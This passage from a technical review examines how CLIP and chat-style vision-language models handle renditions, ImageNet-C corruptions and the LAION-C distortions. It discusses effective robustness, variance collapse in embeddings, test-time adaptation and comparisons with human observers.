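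They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the whole collection. They accepted only confident classifications, which gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which mixed photographs with renditions. They then trained CLIP models on collections of the same size but different contents. The table gives average accuracy over five natural test sets and seven rendition sets, after cleaning.

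| Training images (57 million in each case) | Natural test sets (%) | Rendition test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

CLIP loses more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contains none, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A is about the same as that of a model trained on ordinary LAION data. Natural robustness therefore seems to have at least two sources. CLIP scores high on drawings and paintings largely because it trained on them, while its robustness on unusual photographs comes from the natural images in its training data.

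This also helps explain the RoZ results for vision transformers, where CLIP's average lead came entirely from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The supervised models had probably trained on many additional photographs but perhaps few renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues do find some transfer between the two kinds of image. A model that starts with more natural images needs far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on rendition test sets. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examines whether a model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of other things can recognise a sketch of a dog. Training on a wider range of styles generally helped, but adding a style did not always improve accuracy on classes that had no training images in that style.

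### Effective robustness with two clean test sets

If CLIP has trained on sketches, its ImageNet accuracy may be a poor guide to how well it should do on them. Shi and colleagues, who had shown that the choice of clean test set can reverse a comparison, propose using one clean test set for each source of training data. With clean accuracies $x$ and $y$ on two such sets, the expected accuracy under a shift is

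$$\beta(x,y) = \operatorname{expit}\left(w_x \operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y \operatorname{logit}(y) + b\right).$$

This replaces the usual fitted line with a plane. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

To compare ImageNet models with LAION models, they built a LAION test set by matching captions to ImageNet class names. They fitted the plane to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION images, or on mixtures of the two. For ImageNet-R, the $R^2$ rose from 0.216 with ImageNet accuracy alone to 0.982 with accuracy on both test sets. The next table gives the average effective robustness of the models trained only on LAION, in percentage points.

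| Test set | ImageNet accuracy only | Both clean accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 6.0 | 0.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. CLIP's accuracy on sketches is unchanged, but they predict it partly from its accuracy on LAION images, which serve as a second clean test. If the LAION images include drawings, this test already covers part of the shift, and some of what the usual measure counts as robustness is ordinary accuracy on familiar material.

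The group averages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to the same LAION models. They also tested downloaded LAION-trained OpenCLIP models that they had not used for the fit. The average effective robustness of these models fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, though 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. OpenAI's original CLIP models are harder to assess this way because their training data is not public.

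Shi and colleagues did not apply the method to ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C consists of corrupted ImageNet photographs, so ImageNet accuracy is the obvious clean baseline, but this choice could still partly explain the smaller drop in CLIP's odds.

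## Which corruptions damage zero-shot accuracy, and why

The RoZ averages show CLIP's overall accuracy on ImageNet-C, but not which corruptions lower it most. Adachi and colleagues report accuracy separately for each corruption, using an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B. With the prompt "a photo of a [class name]", the model correctly classified 66.97% of ImageNet photographs and 74.36% of ImageNet-R's renditions, but only 23.06% of ImageNet-C images.

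That contrast is somewhat exaggerated. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, and the 23.06% comes from severity level 5 alone. The same model does much better at the lower levels.

| Severity level | 0 (clean) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy (%) | 67.0 | 56.1 | 48.5 | 42.1 | 32.9 | 23.1 |

Mean accuracy over levels 1 to 5 is 40.5%, close to the 43.9% that RoZ reports for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The largest single drop, almost 11 points, is from clean images to level 1, so even the mildest setting tests this model's robustness.

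### Accuracy by corruption

In *BATCLIP*, Maharana, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on another CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 encoder, using 5,000 images for each ImageNet-C corruption. They also tested it on CIFAR-10-C, the benchmark of small images in ten classes. All the corrupted images in the table are at level 5.

| Corruption | OpenCLIP model, ImageNet-C (%) | Second model, ImageNet-C (%) | Second model, CIFAR-10-C (%) |
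|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 67.0 | 67.7 | 90.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.0 | 11.2 | 37.9 |
| Shot noise | 7.9 | 12.5 | 41.7 |
| Impulse noise | 6.1 | 12.0 | 54.4 |
| Defocus blur | 28.2 | 23.4 | 71.8 |
| Frosted glass blur | 11.8 | 15.2 | 40.9 |
| Motion blur | 19.1 | 24.5 | 67.9 |
| Zoom blur | 17.7 | 22.6 | 73.6 |
| Snow | 27.8 | 32.3 | 73.9 |
| Frost | 27.3 | 29.9 | 77.4 |
| Fog | 34.4 | 35.9 | 70.2 |
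| Brightness | 54.8 | 54.2 | 84.5 |
| Contrast | 17.9 | 17.2 | 62.4 |
| Elastic transformation | 13.4 | 12.7 | 53.8 |
| Pixelation | 36.9 | 31.0 | 47.7 |
| JPEG compression | 36.8 | 33.3 | 59.4 |
| Mean of the fifteen | 23.1 | 24.5 | 61.2 |

Largely the same ImageNet-C corruptions are difficult for both models, and their accuracies across the fifteen corruptions have a correlation of 0.96. Both models have very low accuracy on noisy images, and frosted glass is the most harmful blur for both. Pixelation and JPEG compression are among the milder corruptions.

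This order partly reflects the benchmark's settings. At level 5, Gaussian noise produces a far larger pixel error than JPEG compression does, so the table cannot show that CLIP is inherently worse at handling noise than compression. The order also changes with the encoder. *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) tested the larger ViT-L/14, which reached 27.4% accuracy under Gaussian noise and 39.6% on average. Its accuracy was lowest under frosted glass blur, at 25.3%.

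A model with high accuracy on clean images can still lose much of it on corrupted ones. Maharana and colleagues also tested a SigLIP model with 877 million parameters, whose accuracy fell from 82.0% on clean images to 35.4% on ImageNet-C at severity level 5.

On CIFAR-10-C, pixelation lowers accuracy more than any blur except frosted glass, even though level 5 pixelation there is milder than level 1 pixelation in ImageNet-C. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and CLIP enlarges them to 224 pixels, so any lost detail covers a larger part of the input. Maharana and colleagues found that for most corruptions even level 1 noticeably reduced accuracy.

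### Prompts that describe the damage

Adachi and colleagues tested whether naming the corruption in the prompt, such as fog, improves accuracy. They used the template "a photo of a [class name] corrupted by [corruption name]", had GPT-4o supply ten synonyms for each corruption, and combined the resulting prompts. Mean accuracy fell slightly, from 23.06% to 22.70%, whereas the usual ensemble of 80 templates, which mostly don't mention corruption, raised it to 23.97%. The ensemble gave a larger gain on ImageNet-R, from 74.4% to 76.5%.

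To test whether the model could identify the corruptions, Adachi and colleagues asked it to classify images using the fifteen corruption names as classes. It was right 23.5% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing, but did much better on fog (79.0%), motion blur (75.6%) and defocus blur (68.8%). Naming these three corruptions in the object prompts still reduced accuracy, from 34.4% to 33.4% for fog, from 19.1% to 18.4% for motion blur and from 28.2% to 26.5% for defocus blur.

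Adding "corrupted by fog" to the prompts may also fail to help because the choice between "dog" and "cat" depends on the difference between their text vectors. If the added words add roughly the same vector to every class's text vector, it cancels out in the subtraction. The words can help only if they change the difference between the class vectors in a way that matches what fog does to the images.

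Maharana and colleagues also found that changing the prompt had little effect on accuracy. With a ViT-B/32 encoder, the plain prompt gave a mean accuracy of 23.2% on ImageNet-C, while "a blurry photo of a [class name]", "a low contrast photo of a [class name]" and "a photo of a big [class name]" gave 22.4% to 23.6%.

### JPEG compression and small images

The harm from JPEG compression depends heavily on image size. Chen, Namboodiri and Padget (2023), in *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression*, tested nine of OpenAI's image encoders on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The datasets share nine of their ten classes, but STL-10 images are 96 pixels wide instead of 32. The scores below are average precision over the ten classes, on a scale from 0 to 1, so they are not directly comparable with the accuracies above.

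| Encoder and test set | Original | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.714 | 0.546 | 0.469 | 0.356 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 0.905 | 0.770 | 0.657 | 0.485 |
| ViT-L/14, CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.860 | 0.774 | 0.613 |
| ResNet-50, STL-10 | 0.948 | 0.920 | 0.883 | 0.814 |
| ViT-B/16, STL-10 | 0.983 | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.905 |
| ViT-L/14, STL-10 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.959 |

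At JPEG quality 25, ViT-B/16 loses 0.42 in accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 0.08 on STL-10. JPEG compresses pictures in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which probably explains much of the difference. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 16 blocks, while an STL-10 picture has 144. After CLIP enlarges the picture to 224 pixels, each block is 56 pixels wide for CIFAR-10 and about 19 for STL-10. A rounding error in one block can therefore distort a large part of a CIFAR-10 object.

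Chen and colleagues found the result surprising because CLIP's 400 million training images must include many compressed ones. But few of those are likely to have been 32-pixel images that were compressed and then enlarged. Moderate compression does little harm on STL-10, which is a better guide to ordinary web images.

They also used Integrated Gradients, a method that divides the change in a model's loss among the pixels of the image. In the examples they show, the pixels that mattered formed local clusters for ResNet-50 but a grid across the whole image for ViT-B/32. Compression did not always hurt, since ViT-B/32 classified one ship as an automobile at the original quality but correctly at quality 25.

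### Image embeddings move closer together

Corruption changes only the image embeddings, and Bao and colleagues measured how far apart these are, both between classes and within them. Let $\mathbf{z}_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, $\bar{\mathbf{z}}_c$ the average embedding of the $n_c$ images in class $c$, and $\bar{\mathbf{z}}$ the average over all images. With $C$ classes, the two variances are

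$$V_{\text{between}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lVert\bar{\mathbf{z}}_c-\bar{\mathbf{z}}\rVert^2, \qquad V_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert\mathbf{z}_i-\bar{\mathbf{z}}_c\rVert^2.$$

The total variance is the sum of the between-class variance, which measures how far apart the class averages are, and the within-class variance, which measures how much images of the same class differ.

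Between-class and within-class variance both fell as severity rose for all fifteen corruptions, which Bao and colleagues call variance collapse. Across the clean images and the 75 corrupted settings of CIFAR-100-C, accuracy correlated with between-class variance at 0.98, total variance at 0.94 and within-class variance at 0.86.

To see when closer classes cause errors, suppose that one number summarises each embedding, that the values for dog and cat images are normally distributed around their class averages, and that the model predicts "dog" for any value above zero.

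| Case | Dog average | Cat average | Standard deviation in each class | Dogs misclassified | Cats misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| All distances shrink equally | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Class averages move closer, spread shrinks less | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| All distances shrink, all images shift towards "cat" | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 30.9% | 0.02% |

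The between-class variance is 1 for the clean images and 0.16 in each of the other cases, but the average error ranges from 2.3% to about 16%. Moving the classes closer together causes errors if the images within each class do not move closer together by the same factor, or if all the images shift relative to the fixed text vectors.

Bao and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a simplified model of two classes. Before scaling to length 1, an embedding has four components: a class signal with squared length $m$, unrelated content such as the background ($b$), a change that the corruption makes to every image alike ($s^2d$), and random noise ($s^2n$), where $s$ is the severity. Scaling divides everything by the total, so with many images

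$$V_{\text{between}} \to \frac{m}{m+b+s^2d+s^2n}, \qquad V_{\text{within}} \to \frac{b+s^2n}{m+b+s^2d+s^2n}.$$

With $m=1$, $b=4$, $d=2$ and $n=1$, raising the severity from 0 to 2 reduces the between-class variance from 0.20 to 0.06 and the within-class variance from 0.80 to 0.47. The vector's length is fixed, so as the corruption takes up a larger share of it, less is left for the class signal. If the corruption added only the shared change ($n=0$), both variances would shrink by the same factor, as in the second row of the table. The formulas therefore explain why embeddings move closer together, but fully explaining the errors also requires the noise or a shift relative to the text vectors.

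### Uniformity

Adachi and colleagues describe much the same contraction with a measure that ignores the classes. Their uniformity loss compares pairs of image embeddings:

$$U=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}_1,\mathbf{z}_2}\left[\exp\left(-\lVert\mathbf{z}_1-\mathbf{z}_2\rVert^2\right)\right].$$

The uniformity loss equals 1 if all the embeddings are identical and falls as they spread out. When every class has the same number of images, the average squared distance between two embeddings is twice the total variance, so variance collapse and a rising uniformity loss are closely related.

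| Test images | Accuracy (%) | Uniformity loss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.0 | 0.513 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.4 | 0.500 |
| ImageNet-A | 32.9 | 0.538 |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 54.8 | 0.601 |
| ImageNet-C, JPEG compression | 36.8 | 0.630 |
| ImageNet-C, defocus blur | 28.2 | 0.682 |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 17.9 | 0.744 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 6.0 | 0.855 |

If all pairs of image embeddings were equally far apart, a uniformity loss of 0.513 would mean a cosine similarity of 0.67 between any two, and a loss of 0.855 would mean 0.92. Under strong noise, images of a dog and a lorry have almost the same embedding. Across the fifteen corruptions, the published values give a correlation of −0.90 between accuracy and uniformity loss.

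CLIP is slightly less accurate on ImageNet-A than on JPEG-compressed images, but its ImageNet-A embeddings are almost as spread out as those of ordinary photographs. Its errors on ImageNet-A must therefore have a different cause from its errors on the compressed images. This supports Adachi and colleagues' view that corruptions and natural shifts damage zero-shot classification in different ways, and gives a reason why a model that is robust to one may not be robust to the other.

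The overall distance between the image and text embeddings was 1.291 for clean ImageNet, 1.311 on average for ImageNet-C and 1.348 for ImageNet-R. The model is most accurate on ImageNet-R, so a larger distance between images and text does not explain the errors.

### Fine and coarse patterns

Corruptions also differ in the size of the patterns they affect. Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse ones that span the whole picture (low frequencies) to fine ones that repeat every few pixels (high frequencies). Blur multiplies the strength $X(\omega)$ of the wave with frequency $\omega$ by a factor $K(\omega)$, which is close to 1 for coarse waves and close to 0 for most fine ones. Pixelation and JPEG compression also remove mainly fine detail. Gaussian noise adds equally to all frequencies, but it obscures fine detail first because the fine waves in photographs are much weaker than the coarse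 ones.

ImageNet-C-bar allows a rough comparison of fine and coarse noise. At severity level 5, Adachi and colleagues' model was 21.9% accurate under blue noise, which is mostly fine-grained. It was 46.7% accurate under brownish noise, which is mostly coarse, and 51.2% under Perlin noise, which forms smooth patches. Fine-grained noise seems much more harmful, although the benchmark does not set the three noise types to equal strength.

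Frequency helps explain why some kinds of noise are worse than others, but it poorly predicts how much harm is done across the full list of corruptions. Plasma noise looks like large clouds, yet it reduced accuracy to 20.7%. Lowering the contrast weakens coarse and fine detail by the same factor, but it does more harm than defocus blur, which removes almost all fine detail.

### What test-time adaptation shows about the cause

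A correlation of 0.98 between accuracy and variance does not prove that shrinking variance causes the errors. Stronger corruption lowers both, so they would fall together even if neither affected the other. Between-class variance is also nearly a measure of accuracy itself, because calculating it requires the correct labels.

Test-time adaptation provides better evidence because it changes the embeddings directly. It adjusts a small part of the model while the model processes unlabelled test images. Maharana and colleagues adjusted the normalisation layers, about 0.04% of CLIP's parameters, with three objectives: making predictions more confident, matching each class's average image embedding to its text vector, and pushing the average embeddings of different classes apart. Since the true labels are unknown, they assigned images to classes using the model's predictions. They tested each objective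 separately.

| Objective | ImageNet-C, level 5 (%) | CIFAR-10-C, level 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 24.5 | 61.2 |
| More confident predictions | 24.0 | 60.7 |
| Closer match between images and text | 22.8 | 61.2 |
| Greater distance between classes | 30.1 | 73.2 |
| All three | 30.7 | 73.9 |

Almost all the improvement comes from separating the classes. When the embeddings are already too similar, increasing confidence alone can sharply reduce accuracy. Under Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, it reduced accuracy from 11.2% to 0.9%. This is good evidence that poor separation causes some of the errors.

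Reduced separation between classes does not explain most of the errors, at least on ImageNet-C. Pushing the classes apart recovers about 41% of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10-C but only 13% on ImageNet-C. The method may be partly responsible for this shortfall, since it relies on predictions that are mostly wrong on ImageNet-C. Some of the shortfall may also come from image detail removed by the corruption, which no change to the encoder can restore.

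Mint, the method Bao and colleagues propose, also increases the variance between predicted classes. It raised the accuracy of ViT-L/14 on ImageNet-C from 39.6% to 47.0%. In their CIFAR-100-C tests, between-class variance measured with the true labels also increased. But Mint also moves the text vectors towards the average image embeddings, so the increased variance may not account for the whole gain in accuracy.

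UnInfo, a method from Adachi and colleagues, spreads the embeddings out and makes predictions more confident. It raised accuracy by 0.9 points on clean images, 4.5 at corruption level 3 and about 4 at level 5. They argue that changing only the text vectors or the final predictions cannot work well, because the encoder has already lost the information needed. As evidence, they report that a linear probe trained on ten labelled corrupted images per class reached only 20.7%, below the zero-shot accuracy of 23.1%. But the probe's accuracy may be low because ten images per class are too few to learn 1,000 classes.

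The gains from all three methods show that the corrupted pictures still contain some information that the unadapted encoder fails to use. These gains are not enough to determine how much of the remaining loss a better encoder could avoid.

### Chat-style vision-language models

CLIP can only match an image to descriptions, but newer vision-language models answer questions about images in words. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested eleven such models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. They applied 42 kinds of image change at three severity levels, and seven more, such as mirroring, that have no levels. The questions came from MMBench, which tests visual understanding, and MMMU-Pro, which tests expert reasoning. The main results come from nine of the models, which answer without reasoning first.

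Enlarging the image sixfold lowered MMBench accuracy the most, by 26 to 34 points from clean scores between 85% and 91%. Strong elastic transformation lowered it by 23 to 29 points. JPEG compression at quality 20 lowered it by only 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models.

Some of these differences come from the settings. The strongest Gaussian noise is weaker than ImageNet-C's level 3. Compression at quality 20 lies between ImageNet-C's levels 1 and 2, so the small drop in accuracy from compression does not show that these models would withstand the much heavier compression used to test CLIP. The large drop from enlargement is puzzling because smooth enlargement removes no detail. Saxena and colleagues suspect artefacts from interpolation, the calculation that fills in the new pixels. The way each model resizes or crops very large images could also be responsible.

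They conclude that the models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile", and suggest that this is because the models divide images into patches, which distortion can disrupt. They did not compare encoders to test this explanation. The description is also rather broad, because it rests mainly on enlargement, elastic transformation and zoom blur. Rotation by up to 30 degrees was not among the five most harmful strong changes for any of the nine models on MMBench. Elastic transformation and frosted glass blur are among the most harmful corruptions for CLIP too.

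Turning images upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, and mirroring them lowered scores by 6.9. Unlike blur, these changes can alter the correct answer to a question, such as which object is on the left, so some of the drop may not be a failure of the model.

Two Qwen models designed to reason before answering still lost about 30 points on MMBench under the strongest enlargement.

Severity levels did not reliably predict harm. A higher severity did less harm than a lower one at least once in 30.2% of the combinations of model and image change on MMBench, and in 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. Chance probably explains many of these reversals. The MMMU-Pro sample has only 532 questions, so a typical low-severity drop has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and most drops at that level were no larger than 1 point. Removing the image lowers accuracy by only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, compared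 with 46.7 on MMBench, so severity can also make less difference on MMMU-Pro.

Frosted glass blur is a more convincing exception. On MMBench, the average drop for the InternVL models shrank from 9.8 points at low severity to 8.3 at medium and 7.1 at high, and the Qwen models showed the same pattern. The only setting listed for this corruption is the width of the blur. A wider blur may smooth over the displaced pixels, which would make the image look worse to a person but lower the model's score less.

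## LAION-C: are blur and JPEG artifacts still unfamiliar to web-trained models?

ImageNet-C's blur and noise were a good test of unfamiliar damage when networks trained only on ImageNet's mostly clear photographs. CLIP models train on at least hundreds of millions of web images, many of them blurred, grainy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that a good ImageNet-C score may therefore reflect exposure to the test corruptions during training rather than an ability to generalise. Their benchmark, LAION-C, uses distortions they expect to be rare even on the web.

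Before LAION-C, *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) warned that CLIP's web images might contain the same corruption types as the tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues make a similar argument about drawings and paintings. Training on a corruption tends to help mainly with similar corruptions, as ImageNet-C-bar showed for data augmentation. If web training works the same way, CLIP's accuracy on blurred photographs is weak evidence of how it would handle corruptions that are new to it. For someone who only wants to sort blurred photographs, the accuracy is just as useful whatever its cause.

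Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found images resembling corruptions from all four families. This shows that the dataset contains such images, but not how common they are. ImageNet-C was never completely unfamiliar to ImageNet models either, because ImageNet's own training photographs are JPEG files and some are surely out of focus.

### Six artificial distortions

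Li and colleagues chose the distortions by testing a larger pool on current models. The models performed well on the simpler ones, so the researchers kept six that were harder for models and varied in difficulty for people.

| Distortion | What the program does | What it disrupts | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar average colour | Edges and texture | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
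| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colour channels | Texture and overall layout | 4 regions, shifted by 8% of the width | 20 regions, shifted by 200% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent strokes | Contours and fine detail | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | Visible area and colour | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
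| Stickers | Pastes small pieces of other photographs at random | Visible area and local detail | 100 pieces | 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens the cells of a 14-by-14 grid | Local brightness | Changes of 50 | Changes of 150 to 255 |

(The published description calls the mosaic values both a grid size and a tile size. Only tile size fits the results, because accuracy falls as the number rises.)

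A mosaic of a dog may contain tiny pictures of fruit and boats, so a model has to rely on the overall arrangement and ignore what each tile shows. Stickers create the same problem. Vertical lines and glitches destroy the texture that many networks depend on. The geometric shapes test amodal completion, the ability to perceive a partly hidden object as a whole, which even infants have.

Cameras and websites are unlikely to damage photographs in these ways, and Li and colleagues accept this because they want novel corruptions. Accuracy on mosaics therefore matters only if it indicates a more general ability, unlike accuracy under JPEG compression, which is directly useful to anyone with compressed photographs.

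### Severity set by accuracy

Li and colleagues tuned each LAION-C distortion so that accuracy would fall gradually from nearly perfect to chance. This is standard practice in psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, whereas ImageNet-C uses lists of parameter values without explaining them. At level 5, either people or a ViT-B model should do no better than guessing, which is 6.25% accuracy with 16 classes.

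The distortion levels in the image-quality dataset KADID-10k follow perceived quality instead. *DistortBench* reports that average ratings fall from 4.08 at level 1 to 2.01 at level 5. But these ratings measure how bad a picture looks, and people may still recognise the object in it.

LAION-C's calibration does not make the levels equally hard across distortions. The table gives the accuracy of a very large vision transformer, ViT-H, at each level. It omits the shapes and stickers distortions because their published accuracies by level do not match their published averages.

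| Accuracy (%) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 89.0 | 71.9 | 35.8 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Vertical lines | 79.9 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 19.4 |
| Glitched | 95.9 | 86.2 | 63.6 | 55.6 | 47.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 99.7 | 98.4 | 95.1 | 90.7 | 56.6 |

At level 3, accuracy ranges from 35.8% on mosaics to 95.1% on checkerboards, so severity levels are no more comparable between distortions in LAION-C than in ImageNet-C, at least for this model.

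Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, go further and define severity entirely by human difficulty. They convert each person's accuracy to logits and calculate

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}},$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ is the mean on distorted images, $\bar{l}_{ud}$ the mean on undistorted ones, and $s_{ud}$ the standard deviation on undistorted ones. Suppose people average 95% on clear pictures, a logit of about 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A distortion that lowers them to 73%, a logit of about 1, then scores −4, whether it is a blur or a loss of contrast.

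Xu and colleagues applied this to an existing dataset with 65 combinations of distortion and level, each tested on four people. The combinations fell into four groups by difficulty, and people's mistakes were more alike within a difficulty group than within a type of distortion, which is a good reason to prefer a scale based on difficulty. In the hardest group, people were only guessing and rarely made the same mistakes, so Xu and colleagues consider those images less informative. LAION-C includes a level this hard to leave room for better models. For now, level 5 adds little to a comparison on any distortion where everyone guesses.

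### Models against people

Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, because people cannot reliably choose among 1,000 names. They picked 273 validation photographs for each broad class, excluding any that showed objects from two classes. Six distortions, each at five levels, turn these 4,368 photographs into 131,040 test images. A model's score for "dog" is the average probability it gives to the dog breeds, so broad classes with many members don't gain an advantage.

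The LAION-C evaluation covered 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that answered in words. Nineteen students provided the human results. Each viewed 600 images in a dark room, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. Students who scored well received small cash bonuses.

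The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels.

| Model or observer | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA giant | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's CLIP | 52.6 | 49.8 | 68.2 | 98.6 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 57.8 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP on LAION-2B | 36.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 54.0 | 37.6 | 19.2 | 36.4 |
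| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | 46.4 | 42.8 | 62.0 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 17.6 | 47.1 |
| BEiT-v2 large | 52.4 | 44.8 | 63.2 | 70.2 | 11.8 | 43.8 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people, whereas earlier studies had found people far ahead. The claim holds for accuracy, but the models' lead comes mostly from three distortions. EVA giant and the large CLIP model are far better than anyone at checkerboards, and EVA giant is twice as accurate as the best person on shapes. On mosaics, the best listed model reaches 53.6% accuracy, below the best person, and on glitched images the two are nearly equal.

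The "best person" mean of 55.2% combines the top scores of several people, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions. About six people saw each distortion, and each person's score is based on 300 images, which gives a standard error of roughly 3 points. Chance could therefore explain the small gaps on mosaics, lines and glitches, but not the large gaps.

Li and colleagues estimate that, at the highest level, shapes hide 93% of the object and stickers hide 92%. They suspect that models then identify the object from whatever background is still visible, such as grass or water. They also suggest that models such as EVA cope well with hidden objects because they learned to fill in masked parts of images. But BEiT-v2, which trained on a similar task, handles stickers well and does worse than ResNet-50 on shapes, so the training task cannot be the whole explanation.

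To compare the mistakes of models and people, Li and colleagues use error consistency,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. A model with 60% accuracy and a person with 50% would both be right or both be wrong on half the images by chance. If the actual share is 65%, $\kappa$ is 0.3. Between models and people, $\kappa$ stays below about 0.45, so they often fail on different images.

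It is hard to judge how low that is without knowing how well people agree with each other. Xu and colleagues insist on such a baseline, but it can't be calculated from this experiment because each LAION-C image has only one human response. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) addresses a separate problem, the statistical uncertainty of $\kappa$.

### Does LAION-C separate models better?

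Li and colleagues report that accuracy varies more between models on LAION-C than on older benchmarks. Among nine models pretrained on LAION-2B, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C and about 10 on other test sets.

The figure of 27 appears to mix differences between models with differences between severity levels. Across all sixteen vision models in the main results, from ResNet-50 to EVA giant, the standard deviation of the mean scores is only about 17 points. For the four models pretrained on LAION-2B, it is about 10. LAION-C does separate strong models with similar ImageNet-C scores, but probably by less than the headline comparison suggests.

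The two benchmarks also rank models in a fairly similar order. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau between the two sets of scores was 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means the benchmarks put 83% of model pairs in the same order. A benchmark that measured only exposure to corruptions would be unlikely to match LAION-C this often, though Li and colleagues emphasise the differences. General accuracy may account for much of the similarity.

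### How unfamiliar are the distortions?

Besides the image search, Li and colleagues give two arguments that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C. One is that LAION-C is harder for modern models. Their scores level off near the top on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but are much lower and more varied on LAION-C. Li and colleagues reason that if the same models do much worse on one test, that test is probably less like their training data.

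The argument is partly circular. LAION-C selects its distortions because models find them difficult, then treats the difficulty as a sign of unfamiliarity. A distortion can also be difficult for other reasons. For example, covering nine tenths of an object with stickers removes information that no amount of training on such images would restore.

The other argument uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images through the features that a neural network extracts from them. If the features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

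$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

The FID was computed on features from a CLIP-trained ViT-B, so this evidence is less independent of the first argument than it looks. Corruption shifts CLIP's image embeddings and reduces their spread, and both effects can increase the FID. A distortion that disrupts CLIP's embeddings could therefore produce a high FID even if it were common in the training data. Because the choice of subjects also affects the FID, the distance between LAION and undistorted ImageNet photographs would help show how much the distortions contribute.

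The FID also compares whole collections, so a few thousand unusual images among hundreds of millions hardly change it. But Mintun and colleagues found that rare examples can be enough for a network to learn to handle a corruption. Photo mosaics and glitch art exist on the web. LAION-C's distortions are very likely rarer there than blur, but the FID can't show that web-trained models have never seen anything like them.

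### What fine-tuning adds

Li and colleagues checked whether the distorted images still contain enough information to be classified by fine-tuning the ViT-H model on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same six distortions.

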